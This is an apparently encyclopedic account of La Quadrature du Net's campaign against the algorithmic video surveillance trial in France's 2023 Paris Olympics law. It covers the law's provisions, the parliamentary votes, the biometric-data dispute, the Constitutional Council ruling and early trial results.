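# La Quadrature du Net's campaign against algorithmic video surveillance in the 2023 Paris Olympics law

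## What the law authorised and who opposed it

On 19 May 2023, fourteen months before the Paris Olympics opened, France promulgated a law to prepare for the Games. Much of it dealt with practical matters such as a clinic in the athletes' village, anti-doping tests and the vetting of security staff. Article 10, which had been Article 7 of the government's bill, let police, rescue and transport security services experiment with software that analyses live images from public cameras and drones and warns staff of possible danger. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights association, asked Parliament to reject the article and campaigned against it with other civil society groups. It saw the software as a tool of mass surveillance and expected the experiment to become permanent. Parliament kept the article but added safeguards.

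### From camera to alert

Algorithmic video surveillance (AVS; in French *vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, or VSA) is software that analyses camera images automatically and alerts an operator when it detects something its makers trained it to detect. Renaissance Numérique (2023), a think tank critical of the law, describes it as a layer of algorithms on top of ordinary cameras. The government prefers the term "intelligent videoprotection", according to La Quadrature du Net (2024), which counts the spread of its own term in the press among the campaign's successes. The French data protection authority, the CNIL, also uses the term "augmented cameras".

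In a French town without algorithmic video surveillance (AVS), municipal staff watch the camera feeds in a control room. AVS automates part of that work. Technopolice's *Projet de loi relatif aux Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2023), a dossier that La Quadrature du Net prepared for members of Parliament in January 2023, explains how developers build such a system. Although the dossier comes from an opponent, its technical core describes ordinary supervised machine learning, and Julien Girard, a research engineer, helped to write that part.

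Developers first collect many images, and people label each one according to whether it shows a particular thing, such as a suitcase or a person lying on the ground. A program then searches for features, such as shapes or contrasts between pixels, that separate the labelled examples from everything else. During training, it measures its errors against the labels and adjusts itself until the error rate is low enough. The resulting model can mark the same kind of object in new pictures. Developers add further models to follow moving people and objects from one frame to the next.

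Then the designers write a rule that turns a detection into an alert. The rule may specify a line that nobody should cross, or a length of time. RATP, the Paris transport operator, tested a system in the station hall at Les Halles that picked out people who stood still for more than 300 seconds. The software, installed in the control room or in the camera, runs on the live feed and notifies an operator when the rule applies. The operator looks at the image and decides whether to send anyone.

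Technopolice argues that this sequence is political because somebody chooses the images, the labels and the trigger, and those choices affect what the program flags. If the training images of some suspicious act show many people in tracksuits, the program will treat a tracksuit as a sign of risk, although nobody decided that it should. The company also keeps the model after the contract ends. If it has built a detector for people standing still on a roadway, it can sell much the same detector for people standing still on a pavement, which police could use against begging.

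According to a note from the Sénat, the upper house of the French Parliament, facial recognition turns a face into a template and compares it with one or more stored templates, either to check that two images show the same person or to identify someone. Detecting abandoned luggage requires no such comparison, but commercial products do not always keep the two separate. BriefCam, which some 35 French towns were using according to the Technopolice dossier, offers facial recognition as an option. AVS software can also search recordings, for instance for every man in a yellow T-shirt and black trousers who passed through a district in the last 24 hours. Such a search singles people out without reading their faces, and whether this analysis of bodies counts as biometric became one of the main disputes over the law.

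### La Quadrature du Net and the systems already in place

La Quadrature du Net is a non-profit association based in Paris. In 2019 it launched Technopolice, an initiative to document new police surveillance technology and help local groups oppose it. Members ask public bodies for contracts and technical specifications, publish what they obtain on a shared platform, and take some cases to court or to the CNIL. According to the dossier, Dijon had not answered in more than two years, and Marseille withheld documents even after the commission that advises on access to public records had sided with the association. In September 2022 the association also lodged a complaint with the CNIL, *Plainte au titre de l'article 38 de la loi No 78-17*, on behalf of 15,248 people against the interior minister's practice of authorising video surveillance.

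The association based its main factual claim in 2023 on this research, arguing that French towns were already using AVS and that no law allowed it. La Quadrature du Net's *S'opposer à la vidéosurveillance automatisée* (2022) gives three examples. Marseille was working with the company SNEF to spot "abnormal" behaviour. Suresnes, west of Paris, had let the company XXII train its algorithms on the town's residents. Roubaix had installed BriefCam, which can follow a person from camera to camera. By May 2024 the association was claiming that there were hundreds of illegal systems, though this is its own figure.

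Official texts support a more cautious version of the claim. In February 2025 the law committee of the Sénat wrote that the Olympics law had given a framework to practices that transport operators and local authorities already used, and whose legality had been uncertain. The CNIL (2024), the data protection authority, states in its guidance that a local authority may not run algorithms on its street cameras, even to catch people dumping rubbish, unless a legal text authorises it. The committee did not go as far as the association, which calls the practices illegal, but on the CNIL's reading a town without such a text had no right to run the software.

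At a Senate law committee hearing on security for the Games, the interior minister, Gérald Darmanin, said, as Technopolice quotes him, that his ministry put such systems in place only where the law expressly allowed it. Technopolice contrasted this with a February 2022 ministry circular on crime-prevention subsidies, which favoured towns that tried out automated image analysis for dangers such as unusual crowd movements or fires. The circular added "within the legal limits", so it does not prove that the ministry knowingly paid for unlawful systems, but it does show that the state was encouraging towns to experiment more than a year before Parliament voted. In November 2023, after the vote, the investigative outlet Disclose made a more serious accusation, reporting that the national police, the gendarmerie and some municipal forces had used BriefCam for years knowing that this was illegal.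 The deputy Ugo Bernalicis later questioned the interior minister about it in *Utilisation par l'État et les collectivités de logiciels de surveillance*.

La Quadrature du Net's campaign against the bill included an open letter, proposed amendments and a joint brief by five associations. Among them were the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, France's long-established human rights league, and CREIS-Terminal, a group of researchers and teachers who study computing and society. In the brief, La Quadrature du Net (2023) and its partners also criticised the article on body scanners at event entrances. Renaissance Numérique, which is not an activist group, called the trial of algorithmic video surveillance a "pseudo-experiment".

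### What Article 10 allows

The Official Journal text, *LOI no 2023-380 du 19 mai 2023* (2023), allows the experiment well beyond the Games. The experiment's sole permitted purpose is the security of sporting, recreational or cultural events that are particularly exposed to terrorism or to serious threats to people's safety because of the size of the crowd or the circumstances, so a concert can qualify as well as an Olympic final. The images may come from fixed cameras that already have a permit or from cameras on drones and other aircraft. They may cover the venue and its surroundings, public transport vehicles and stations, and the roads that lead there.

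The software may only detect "predetermined events" in real time, meaning situations the government has listed by decree because they may present or reveal one of those risks. The experiment therefore does not cover searching old recordings for a man in a yellow T-shirt. Alerts may go to the national police and gendarmerie, fire and rescue services, municipal police, and the internal security services of RATP and the national railway SNCF.

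Parliament put the strictest limits in the fourth paragraph. The systems may not use biometric identification or facial recognition, and nobody may link them automatically to other files of personal data. The same paragraph states that they process no biometric data, which EU law defines as data that allow or confirm a person's unique identification and result from technical processing of their physical, physiological or behavioural traits. Opponents disputed that software that analyses bodies could avoid processing such data. The systems may only produce a signal that names the event, and this signal cannot by itself be the basis for a decision about an individual or a prosecution. The words "by itself" leave the police considerable discretion, since an officer who follows up an alert and sees an offence can act on what they see.

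The law requires approval in stages. The government issues a decree after hearing the CNIL, and attaches an assessment of the expected benefit and the risks. The state may develop the software, commission it or buy it. An administrative authority must certify that the software meets the law's technical requirements before any service can use it. These include representative training data, a test under realistic conditions, an automatic log of alerts and a means of stopping the system at any time. The prefect, who represents the state in each *département* (in Paris, the prefect of police), then authorises each use. The prefect must find the use proportionate and publish a reasoned decision that names the event and the area. An authorisation lasts a month at most, but the prefect can renew or suspend it. The service in charge keeps a register of what followed each alert.

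Parliament added some of these safeguards. According to *JO 2024 Loi du 19 mai 2023 Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2023), a page from Vie publique, the government's public information service, amendments by members of Parliament introduced the duty to inform the public beforehand, the requirements on human control and risk management, training for staff who see the alerts, and a role for members in the evaluation. However, the authorities need not inform the public where circumstances prevent it or where notice would defeat the purpose of the surveillance.

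Supporters could fairly say that no French town had ever run AVS under conditions like these. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2023) records one of them citing the ban on facial recognition and the certificate of conformity in the law committee on 8 March 2023. Technopolice had already argued that several of the technical guarantees could not work. A log shows that the software flagged a running person, for example, but engineers cannot reconstruct from it how a deep neural network reached that result. This objection is sound, but an inspector can still use a log of alerts to count the false ones. Technopolice's point about training images is harder to answer. The law lets the state use real footage to improve the detectors for up to twelve months after recording. The state must destroy the footage when the experiment ends, but the law does not require it to destroy the models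 trained on that footage.

The government also had to give Parliament an evaluation by 31 December 2024 and publish it online. Two deputies and two senators were to take part in the evaluation, including at least one member of an opposition group from each house.

The implementing decree, no. 2023-828, followed on 28 August 2023, according to a table of implementing measures from the Assemblée nationale. Its list of predetermined events includes the four that appeared in the first authorisations. The Paris police prefecture issued these in April 2024, citing the crowds at football matches and concerts, so that SNCF and RATP could run software from the start-up Wintics in some stations. La Quadrature du Net gives the four as:

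- a person entering or standing in a prohibited or sensitive area;
- too great a density of people;
- a crowd movement;
- an abandoned object.

None of these requires the software to identify anyone. The first three do require it to detect human bodies, and the argument about biometric data starts from that requirement.

### The calendar and the three end dates

The government used the accelerated procedure, under which each house reads a bill once before a joint committee of deputies and senators tries to agree on a common text. The bill's passage took less than five months.

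| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | The Council of State, which advises the government on draft laws, gives its opinion |
| 22 December 2022 | The government tables the bill in the Senate, with AVS as Article 7 |
| 18 January 2023 | The Senate's law committee reports |
| 31 January 2023 | The Senate passes the bill at first reading |
| 8–9 March 2023 | The National Assembly's law committee examines Article 7 and files its text |
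| 22–23 March 2023 | The Assembly debates Article 7 in full session |
| 4 April 2023 | The joint committee meets |
| 11 April 2023 | The Assembly adopts the final text |
| 12 April 2023 | The Senate adopts the final text, with AVS as Article 10 |
| 17 April 2023 | More than sixty deputies refer the law to the Constitutional Council |
| 17 May 2023 | The Council upholds Article 10, with a reservation on how to interpret it |
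| 19 May 2023 | The President promulgates the law |

The AVS article was Article 7 of the bill but was renumbered in the law as adopted. The adopted law's Article 7 was in the chapter on doping. The Conseil constitutionnel struck down that article because Parliament had added it in breach of the rules on amendments, but left the AVS article in place.

Accounts of the law also differ on when the experiment was to end, because the date changed as the bill went through parliament. The original bill, Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif aux jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques de 2024* (2022), set the end date at 30 June 2025, and the government explained that a proper evaluation needed the time. The version that the Assembly debated in March 2023 had December 2024 instead. On 22 March the deputy Sandra Regol complained that even a trial ending in December 2024 went far beyond the Games (Assemblée nationale,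 2023), and speakers the next day gave the date as 31 December (Assemblée nationale, *1re séance du 23 mars 2023*, 2023). *Amendement No 271*, which Breton and Seitlinger proposed to that same version, still has June 2025 in its explanatory note, most likely a leftover from the original bill.

The law allowed the experiment to run until 31 March 2025. That date appears in the final text, which the Sénat adopted on 12 April 2023 after the joint committee, and in the Official Journal. It was three months earlier than the government had asked for, but more than six months after the Paralympic Games closed on 8 September 2024.

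## The campaign in Parliament, January to May 2023

La Quadrature du Net asked Parliament to reject Article 7 outright and proposed no milder version. It made the request in the Technopolice dossier, dated 21 January 2023 and addressed to all members of both houses. The Senate passed the bill ten days later, but the Assembly did not examine the article until March, so deputies had more time than senators to consider the dossier.

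### The dossier and the officials' petition

Technopolice expected safeguards to fail, so it did not ask for better ones. It described legalising AVS one use at a time as a dead end, and it considered the regulation of ordinary video surveillance to have failed already. Most of the dossier gives technical and legal reasons for a ban, but it opens with a political argument that several deputies later reused.

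According to this argument, governments use the Olympics to pass security measures that they could not pass in normal times. Technopolice took the idea from researchers such as Jules Boykoff, who compares the process to Naomi Klein's "shock doctrine", in which governments exploit a disaster rather than a celebration. Its best example was Japan, where the government used the Tokyo Games to pass an "anti-conspiracy" law after three earlier attempts had failed. It also cited French emergency powers that later became ordinary law, and the French intelligence services' "black boxes", algorithms that scan connection data for signs of terrorism, which began as a trial. Technopolice told members it was perfectly clear that AVS would not disappear after 2025, which the examples made reasonable to suspect but could not prove.

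A second appeal, Technopolice's *Pétition des élu·es français.es contre la vidéosurveillance algorithmique*, called on every member of Parliament to vote against Article 7. It dates from when the bill's end date was still June 2025. Municipal, departmental and regional councillors, deputies and senators could all sign it. They had to state their office and any party, preferably from an official email address, and Technopolice refused signatures from the far right.

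Town councillors have no vote on a bill, but towns run many of the cameras that AVS would use, so Technopolice cited Montpellier as an example. Its council had voted in December 2022 to prohibit AVS, making it the first French commune to do so, according to the petition. Technopolice also argued that a trial would be hard to reverse, because public bodies that had paid for the software and trained tens of thousands of staff to use it would have a strong reason to keep it.

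The campaign's figures for existing use did not agree well. The dossier listed some 35 towns with BriefCam's software, while the petition gave a figure of more than 200. *Amendement no AC68* (Vannier, Abomangoli et al., 2023) cited La Quadrature du Net's estimate that at least fifty towns, and probably more than a hundred, had AVS of any make. The counts may cover different things, since a town can own the software without switching on the analysis. Even so, the campaign needed a firmer number to support its accusation of widespread illegality by towns.

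### The open letter

In early March the campaign gained foreign support when thirty-eight civil society organisations wrote to the deputies. The signatories included the freedom of expression organisation ARTICLE 19, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and two associations of football supporters. The letter is available in English (ARTICLE 19's *Civil society public letter on the proposed French law*) and French (ARTICLE 19's *Lettre de la société civile aux députés français*).

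The signatories argued that constant analysis of public places would discourage people from meeting and protesting, and would most affect those who spend long hours there, such as homeless people. They said the software would process biometric data, whatever the bill stated, because it has to pick individuals out from their surroundings. They also said the government had not shown that the measure was necessary or proportionate. Finally, they warned that exceptional powers tend to become normal, so AVS might well continue after 2025 and set a precedent for other European countries.

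The organisations made a softer request than the dossier had, asking deputies to "consider rejecting" the article and to discuss the matter further with civil society. One of their examples was also weak. They warned against classifying begging or stationary gatherings as "atypical", but Article 7 named neither and left the list of detectable events to a decree. The example did make sense as a warning about what a government could put on that list.

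La Quadrature du Net's role in the letter is unclear. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which works on the rules that govern civil society groups, says in its *Civil society open letter on the proposed French law* (2023) that it led the letter with La Quadrature du Net and Amnesty International France. The digital rights network EDRi gives a similar account in *The AI video surveillance measures in the Olympics Games 2024 law* (2023), crediting itself, those three groups and 34 others. Yet La Quadrature du Net is not among the 38 names on either the English or the French version. It probably helped to organise the letter without signing it. The published signatories are almost all foreign or international, and deputies who used the letter presented it as outside support.

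ECNL lists seven items of coverage, including articles in Politico, Al Jazeera and Jacobin. Two are pages by signatories, Human Rights Watch and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The item in Le Monde is an opinion piece published on 22 March. The Assembly voted that evening on whether to delete the article on algorithmic video surveillance from the bill.

On 17 March, 41 members of the European Parliament sent a letter of their own against Article 7. They included negotiators of the AI Act, the EU's draft regulation on artificial intelligence. The open letter had also warned of a possible conflict with that regulation. When deputies raised this point, Sacha Houlié, who chaired the Assembly's law committee, replied that if the EU did ban such processing, the opponents would get what they wanted without any French law.

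### What the law committee changed

The law committee finished its work on Article 7 in the week of the open letter. It rejected *Amendement no CL356* (Regol, Iordanoff and colleagues, 2023), the Ecologists' proposal to delete the article. Vannier and his colleagues from La France insoumise, the largest party of the left, also failed to replace the article with a one-sentence ban.

Smaller requests were more successful. With *Amendement no CL201*, Belluco, Regol and colleagues (2023) secured a rule that the government must publish its evaluation online. They justified it with a survey by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish group that had signed the open letter, and the rule became law. This is the clearest case of material from the campaign's allies contributing to a change in the text. The committee also agreed that the authorities should inform mayors and that the state's cybersecurity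 agency should help check the software.

The change that drew the most attention was moving the trial's end date from June 2025 to December 2024. The Communists had also asked for this, but the committee did it by adopting an amendment from Renaissance, President Macron's party. Although the amendment cannot be credited to the campaign, the campaign may have made the majority more willing to shorten the trial.

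According to the committee's record, published by the Assemblée nationale, La France insoumise asked for the source code of the algorithms. Ugo Bernalicis argued that the only way to check whether the software stayed within the law was to see the code. He predicted that La Quadrature du Net would win any court case against such a system, because the bill banned biometric processing while the software analysed how bodies move. Yoann Gillet of the far-right Rassemblement national replied that terrorists would learn from published code how to evade detection. The rapporteur, Guillaume Vuilletet, noted that neither the Council of State nor the CNIL had called for the code to be published, and the committee rejected the request.

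Vuilletet was more open about the trial's purpose. He explained that a legislative experiment tests an exception to the law, which Parliament can make permanent if the results are conclusive. Sandra Regol asked what would count as conclusive.

### The debate in full session

The bill reached the full Assembly on 20 March, the day the government survived a no-confidence vote over its pension reform by nine votes. Regol asked for a pause, citing the state of the country and the government's fragile position (Assemblée nationale, *Deuxième séance du lundi 20 mars 2023*, 2023). A deputy from the majority answered that the Assembly would seldom sit if it stopped for every demonstration. In *Amendement no 606*, Iordanoff, Chatelain and colleagues (2023) linked the disputes over surveillance and pensions, calling AVS a symptom of a government losing its legitimacy.

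Deputies still debated Article 7 at length. They filed roughly 770 amendments to the bill, about 180 of them on this article, which Le Priol (2023), in *JO 2024 : l'intelligence artificielle rendra-t-elle la vidéosurveillance plus efficace ?*, called the most controversial in the bill. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 2e séance du mercredi 22 mars 2023* (2023) shows twelve identical amendments to delete it, from nearly every part of the opposition. Houlié accused the opponents of using the article as a pretext because they disliked the Games. That was true of some, such as Danielle Simonnet of La France insoumise, who said openly that she had always opposed the French bid. The accusation does not fit the others well. Stéphane Peu said that the Communists wanted to vote for the bill. Nicolas Dupont-Aignan, from the nationalist right, had installed many cameras as a mayor.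 Xavier Breton, a conservative who also sought deletion in *Amendement no 264* (Breton and Seitlinger, 2023), told the Assembly that he favoured stronger security for the Games.

The Socialists wanted strict rules instead of a ban, and Roger Vicot presented a complete rewrite. It would have limited the software to detecting abandoned luggage and the trial to the period of the Games. The state would have had to develop the software itself, with the agreement of the CNIL and of the local councils concerned. Vicot argued that a system with a single task would make fewer mistakes than one with many. Houlié objected that the police needed to spot dangerous crowd movements, above all at metro exits, and that developers had to train the algorithms before the Games began. The rewrite won 25 votes, one fewer than the proposal for deletion. La Quadrature du Net's refusal to bargain seems to have lost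 it few votes in the chamber, since a detailed compromise won no more support.

| Date (2023) | Proposal | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | Delete Article 7 | 26 | 90 |
| 22 March | Socialist rewrite | 25 | 72 |
| 22 March | End the trial with the Games | 38 | 78 |
| 22 March | Restrict AVS to within 100 metres of an event | 20 | 57 |
| 23 March | Adopt Article 7 as amended | 59 | 14 |
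| 11 April | Adopt the whole bill | 244 | 57 |

Deputies used the campaign's material in several amendments. *Amendement no 531* (Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2023) quoted La Quadrature du Net at length on the state's new power to classify and evaluate everyone's movements, and adopted the dossier's account of the Olympics as a showcase for security technology. The same deputies cited the open letter in two fallback proposals. *Amendement no 533* (Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2023) would have ended the trial on 8 September 2024, and *Amendement no 534* (Martin, Abomangoli and colleagues, 2023) would have banned the technology from 1 January 2025. The Assembly rejected all three amendments.

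Technopolice had refused the Rassemblement national's signatures, but one of the party's deputies, Stéphanie Galzy, made a similar argument in the Assembly. She said the government was exploiting an exceptional moment, when political rules can be suspended for a time, to pass measures that would be impossible in normal times. Her wording matches the dossier's introduction almost phrase for phrase, although she did not credit it. Houlié remarked that he had first thought a member of La France insoumise was speaking.

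Her party supported AVS during the Games and voted against deletion, so it did not share the campaign's aim, but it wanted to limit where and for how long the authorities could use the software. Galzy's own amendment would have confined its use to within 100 metres of an event. The party and La France insoumise filed the same amendment on the end date, and the two versions together drew 38 votes to the majority's 78, the opponents' best result of the evening.

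The reasons given for keeping the December date were not entirely consistent. Houlié and Gérald Darmanin, the interior minister, said the authorities would have to destroy the data when the trial ended, so they needed three more months for the evaluation. The Ecologist Jérémie Iordanoff had already argued that they could stop running the software in September and study the results afterwards. Darmanin then said AVS could also be useful at football matches and Christmas markets. This is a legitimate argument for a longer trial, but it has little to do with evaluation, and Breton took it as a sign that the government meant to make AVS permanent. Darmanin denied that the ministry wanted this and said only Parliament could decide it.

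Opponents did get the minister to be more specific about what the software would look for. On 8 March Houlié had spoken of detecting "suspicious behaviour". Two weeks later, Élisa Martin asked whether that would include a homeless person lying in a station. After Bernalicis pressed the same point, Darmanin replied that the bill dealt with situations and had never mentioned suspicious behaviour. His examples were a crowd movement, a bottleneck and a bag on the ground. He also promised that the government would publish the full list only after a positive opinion from the CNIL. That went further than the law, which requires the government to consult the CNIL but not to follow its advice. Earlier that evening, the Assembly had rejected the Socialist rewrite, which would have required CNIL approval.

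The deputies finished debating the article the next morning. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral, 1re séance du jeudi 23 mars 2023* (2023) records one last attempt to give the association a formal role. Vicot proposed adding data protection groups to the evaluation, and Antoine Léaument of La France insoumise suggested La Quadrature du Net by name. The Assembly refused, and also declined to include the Defender of Rights, the independent authority that had criticised the bill. Darmanin argued that a body which oversees the government should not be both judge and party in the same matter. Bernalicis replied that the Defender would evaluate the system but have no part in running it.

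Jean-Claude Raux, an Ecologist, then asked for a ten-year moratorium. He argued that the country could not debate the bill calmly during a social crisis, while the government was rushing it through under the accelerated procedure. Houlié replied that the public debate was taking place in the chamber. A few minutes later, only 73 of the Assembly's 577 deputies voted on Article 7, though attendance is often thin for votes on single articles. The opponents were far behind in every recorded vote, so a quieter week would probably not have changed the result, but it might have brought the issue to more people outside Parliament.

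### The final text

By 23 March, the Assembly had approved Article 7 only at first reading. Deputies had cut six months from the trial, and the Assembly's committee had added the duty to publish the evaluation, among other changes. An ECNL update of that date wrongly said that Parliament had passed the law and had only shortened the trial. The final text, which followed the joint committee, restored three of the six months. The Sénat (2023) lists Bernalicis, Regol, Vicot, Peu and Jean-Félix Acquaviva, all opponents of the article, among the joint committee's members, probably as alternates.

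The Assembly approved the joint text on 11 April, with 21 abstentions (Datan, *Vote n° 1409*, 2023). Because that vote covered the whole bill, it is a poor guide to what deputies thought of AVS. Opponents then took the law to the Constitutional Council, where they contested provisions including the AVS article, according to the government's written defence of 10 May (Gouvernement, 2023).

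## The dispute over biometric data, necessity and usefulness

The deputies who took the law to the Constitutional Council in April 2023 argued, among other things, that AVS would inevitably process biometric data, which Article 10 prohibited. La Quadrature du Net had been making that argument since January. The argument matters because police may process biometric data only when absolutely necessary, and the association thought AVS could never meet that standard.

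### Prohibit, regulate or authorise

La Quadrature du Net wanted AVS banned. Technopolice compared it with human cloning, which legislators debated and then prohibited because of its inherent dangers. La Quadrature worried most that AVS would let police track far more people. Police need so many officers to follow a political opponent around a city that they seldom do it, whereas software could follow anyone from camera to camera with almost no effort. Article 10 did not authorise that kind of tracking, so this was an argument about what the technology would lead to.

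The CNIL and the Council of State accepted a trial under strict conditions. In July 2022 the CNIL had written that AVS changed the degree and nature of street surveillance, and that only lawmakers could decide whether it was legitimate, by passing a specific law after a democratic debate. In its opinion on the bill, it called even an experimental deployment a turning point. Both texts appear in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), the report by the trial's official evaluation committee (Comité d'évaluation). The Council of State considered the system unprecedented but saw no constitutional or treaty objection to a trial limited in time and place. It asked for a principle of "human primacy", under which the software runs only while people supervise it, and Parliament wrote that into the law.

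The government's case for algorithmic video surveillance began with the security failures at the Champions League final on 28 May 2022. Afterwards, both its delegate for major sporting events and a Senate inquiry recommended a legal framework for software that counts people and detects crowd movements. A risk analysis for the Games, which drew on 25 public and private bodies, put lone gunmen, abandoned objects, intrusions and dense crowds among the most serious dangers. Staff could not watch every camera for all of these, since SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and a few dozen people to monitor them. Ministers and rapporteurs added that the software would not recognise faces and that a human would decide how to respond to each alert. Sacha Houlié told deputies that they might distrust the government but could not distrust the CNIL, although the government was free to ignore the CNIL's advice.

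### Is a 300-second alert biometric?

Under EU law, data is biometric if it results from specific technical processing, relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows that person to be uniquely identified. Technopolice argued that AVS always meets all three conditions, which would make the bill's statement to the contrary worthless. It was right that a country cannot avoid an EU definition by declaring in national law that it does not apply.

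RATP's earlier test at Les Halles, with its 300-second limit on standing still, shows how the conditions apply. (The 2023 decree does not list standing still, although an alert for presence in a "sensitive" area could come close.) The software outlines bodies in the video and follows them from frame to frame, which is specific technical processing. Standing still is behaviour, so the alert probably meets the second condition too. The third condition is harder to judge. To count to 300, the program has to establish that the body in the last frame is the same one as in the first, which singles out one person from everyone else in the hall. But it does not establish who that person is, and it need not be able to recognise them the next day.

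Technopolice considers singling someone out to be enough, relying on guidelines on video devices from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The passages it quotes support the view that software can identify a person uniquely without learning their name. But one concerns a system that detects when someone returns to the monitored area or enters another one, for instance to keep showing them personalised advertising, and the other concerns a system that detects specific visitors to a shopping centre and follows them. The first clearly involves recognising a person again, and on the most natural reading the second does too, whereas a timer that discards its data when the person walks away does not.

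On the narrower reading, then, software uniquely identifies someone only if it can pick out the same person at another time or place. French practice has been at least this permissive. In 2019 the CNIL approved an SNCF trial of "non-biometric" tools for following people. SNCF and RATP later joined Prevent, a European project that searched for the owner of an abandoned bag by clothing colour and general shape. The Comité d'évaluation also describes those searches as non-biometric, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's examples, since the software has to find the same person again.

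Two other sources cited by Technopolice fit the narrower reading better than they fit Technopolice's own. In October 2022 the Defender of Rights included "augmented" video among biometric technologies. However, the Defender used the term broadly, for an opinion survey, and in the same passage reserved the legal category for processing that can establish a unique identity. The dossier also reports that members of the European Parliament wanted the AI Act to cover "biometrics-based data", meaning bodily data that do not serve to identify anyone uniquely. Technopolice saw this as a way to end a sterile argument, but the proposal would have been largely redundant if the existing definition already covered such data.

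Technopolice also argued that the data "allow" identification later, because officers will find the person who set off the alert. By that reasoning, almost any camera image would be biometric, because an officer can always act on what it shows.

The software that SNCF used in 2024 drew outlines around people and objects, used them to decide whether to raise an alert, and deleted them immediately. The operator received only the camera, date, time and type of event. The association's reading looks too broad for a system like that, or for a simple 300-second timer. The reading is much stronger if the software uses clothing or gait to find a person again after they pass behind a pillar or move to another camera.

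La Quadrature du Net had hoped its case against Marseille would help settle the question. The administrative court dismissed the case in June 2023, and the appeal court annulled that judgment in October 2024, but neither ruled on whether the software was lawful.

### Necessity and the safeguards

If the data are biometric, the police must show that using them is absolutely necessary. Technopolice took this to mean that no less intrusive method could achieve the same aim, and it had precedents for demanding proof. The CNIL had rejected facial recognition at the entrances of two secondary schools because the entrances could reasonably be secured by other means. In December 2020 the Council of State had ruled against police drones at demonstrations because the interior minister had not shown that the police needed them to keep order.

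According to Technopolice, the government never explained in its impact study why conventional security would not be enough for the Games. In *Contribution extérieure*, a joint submission to the Constitutional Council, Piédallu, Dujardin and colleagues (2023) added that nobody had given Parliament a study of how well the software worked. Supporters could answer that a trial was the way to find out. That is reasonable under an ordinary proportionality test, but absolute necessity requires the justification before the processing starts. Technopolice weakened its case by asserting that other means of ensuring security would always exist. If that were true, the test would amount to a ban, because no evidence could satisfy it.

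The objections to the safeguards apply whether or not the surveillance is called "biometric". Piédallu and colleagues pointed out that poor and marginalised people spend more time in public places, so they appear more often in street footage. Even an accurate dataset of the street can therefore over-represent them, which is why the five organisations refused to call this a "bias" that engineers could correct. The choice of what to detect adds to the problem. The company Evitech, for example, listed frequent stops, a crouching figure and walking too slowly as suspicious behaviour. Homeless people, whom the open letter had also mentioned, would set off such alerts more often than others.

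In response, the law required representative data and measures against bias, and the government's decree left out most of what Evitech advertised. The decree lists a person on the ground only "following a fall". This legally excludes somebody asleep in a station, but the software still has to distinguish a sleeping person from one who has fallen. When the Paris police tried detecting people on the ground, the software could not reliably distinguish a person from any other object of similar size, and the police dropped the function.

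Piédallu and colleagues also argued that nobody can guarantee that a neural network ignores skin colour, because its workings are opaque. Testing can partly address this, because inspectors can compare error rates between groups without knowing how the network reached each result. Before the state chose its suppliers, the national metrology laboratory tested five products, using criteria discussed with CNIL staff and footage that the interior ministry had produced. Results on prepared footage are only a rough guide, and the software performed differently in real stations.

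Opponents also objected that companies would train their products on the public and keep the benefit. This happened less than they feared. The suppliers had trained their models beforehand, and the models did not learn from the live feeds. The Comité d'évaluation explains that the legal framework did not allow the collection of more training footage. This explanation is odd, because the law expressly permitted the use of a sample. However, the companies did use operators' error reports to improve later versions.

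Supporters relied mainly on the human who checks each alert. In its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), the national human rights commission (CNCDH) warned of automation bias, the tendency to follow whatever a computer recommends. It feared that operators would carry out the software's suggestions instead of checking them. During the trial, the software named the event but did not mark the part of the image that had triggered the alert. RATP would have liked such a marker, while SNCF preferred its staff to study the image without being steered. SNCF's preference is a sensible precaution against automation bias, though leaving out the marker makes a mistaken alert harder to understand.

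### The Constitutional Council's decision

La Quadrature du Net and its partners, including a lawyers' union and a magistrates' union, sent their submission on 19 April 2023. It was one of several outside contributions in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Liste des contributions extérieures* (2023). The five organisations put forward five grounds against Article 10:

- nobody had shown that the measure was necessary;
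- constant analysis of public space destroyed the essence of the right to privacy;
- the intrusion was manifestly disproportionate;
- Parliament had left the definition of the detectable events to the government;
- private companies would in effect exercise police powers by designing the alerts.

They drew on a February 2023 judgment in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had treated automated analysis of data as an intrusion separate from the original collection. The Conseil constitutionnel accepted something close to this in its *Décision n° 2023-850 DC du 17 mai 2023* (2023). It found that AVS does not change how cameras collect images but can considerably increase the number and precision of the facts that the state extracts from them, and that AVS therefore needed special safeguards.

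The judges then held that Article 10 provided enough safeguards. It served the constitutional aim of preventing threats to public order, and a risk to property alone could not justify using the software. They gave weight to the prefect's authorisation, which a court could review, and to human control of the alerts. They also allowed Parliament to leave the list of events the software would detect to a decree, provided that each event really could indicate a risk of terrorism or serious harm.

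Under the law, a prefect "may" suspend or end an authorisation when the conditions for it no longer hold. The judges' one reservation was that the prefect must end it immediately in that case.

On biometrics, the Constitutional Council did not examine how the software works. It noted that the law prohibited the use of biometric data and made the government responsible for choosing events that software could detect without such data. The Council thus assumed that such events exist, which the opponents denied. It also did not apply the EU test of absolute necessity, because it does not review laws against treaties in this procedure. Piédallu and colleagues had acknowledged this and offered European case law only as inspiration. The campaign lost on the constitutional question, but its main argument under EU law remained undecided.

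The decision also gave the evaluation legal weight. Before making the system permanent, Parliament would have to consider how well it had prevented threats to public order, given its intrusion on privacy. The judges could then review the system's constitutionality again.

### What the trial found

Operators first used the software live in April 2024, around a Black Eyed Peas concert. By the end of December they had used it at 33 events: 14 for the Paris police, eight for RATP, seven for SNCF and four for Cannes, the only town to take part. At its peak the trial covered about 70 locations and 800 cameras. The ministry had paid about €880,000 by early January 2025. It never used the software with drones, because it judged the technology too immature.

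The state divided the contract into lots to test several products, but nearly all the deployments took place in the Paris region, where Wintics ranked first. Only Cannes used a competitor, Videtics. Little can therefore be concluded from the results about AVS in general.

The evaluation committee had an independent chair and included parliamentarians and the services that used the software. Sandra Regol, who had tried to delete the article in 2023, joined in November 2024. The committee had about nine months to do its work. It heard from La Quadrature du Net and relied largely on figures from the services, which each chose their own indicators.

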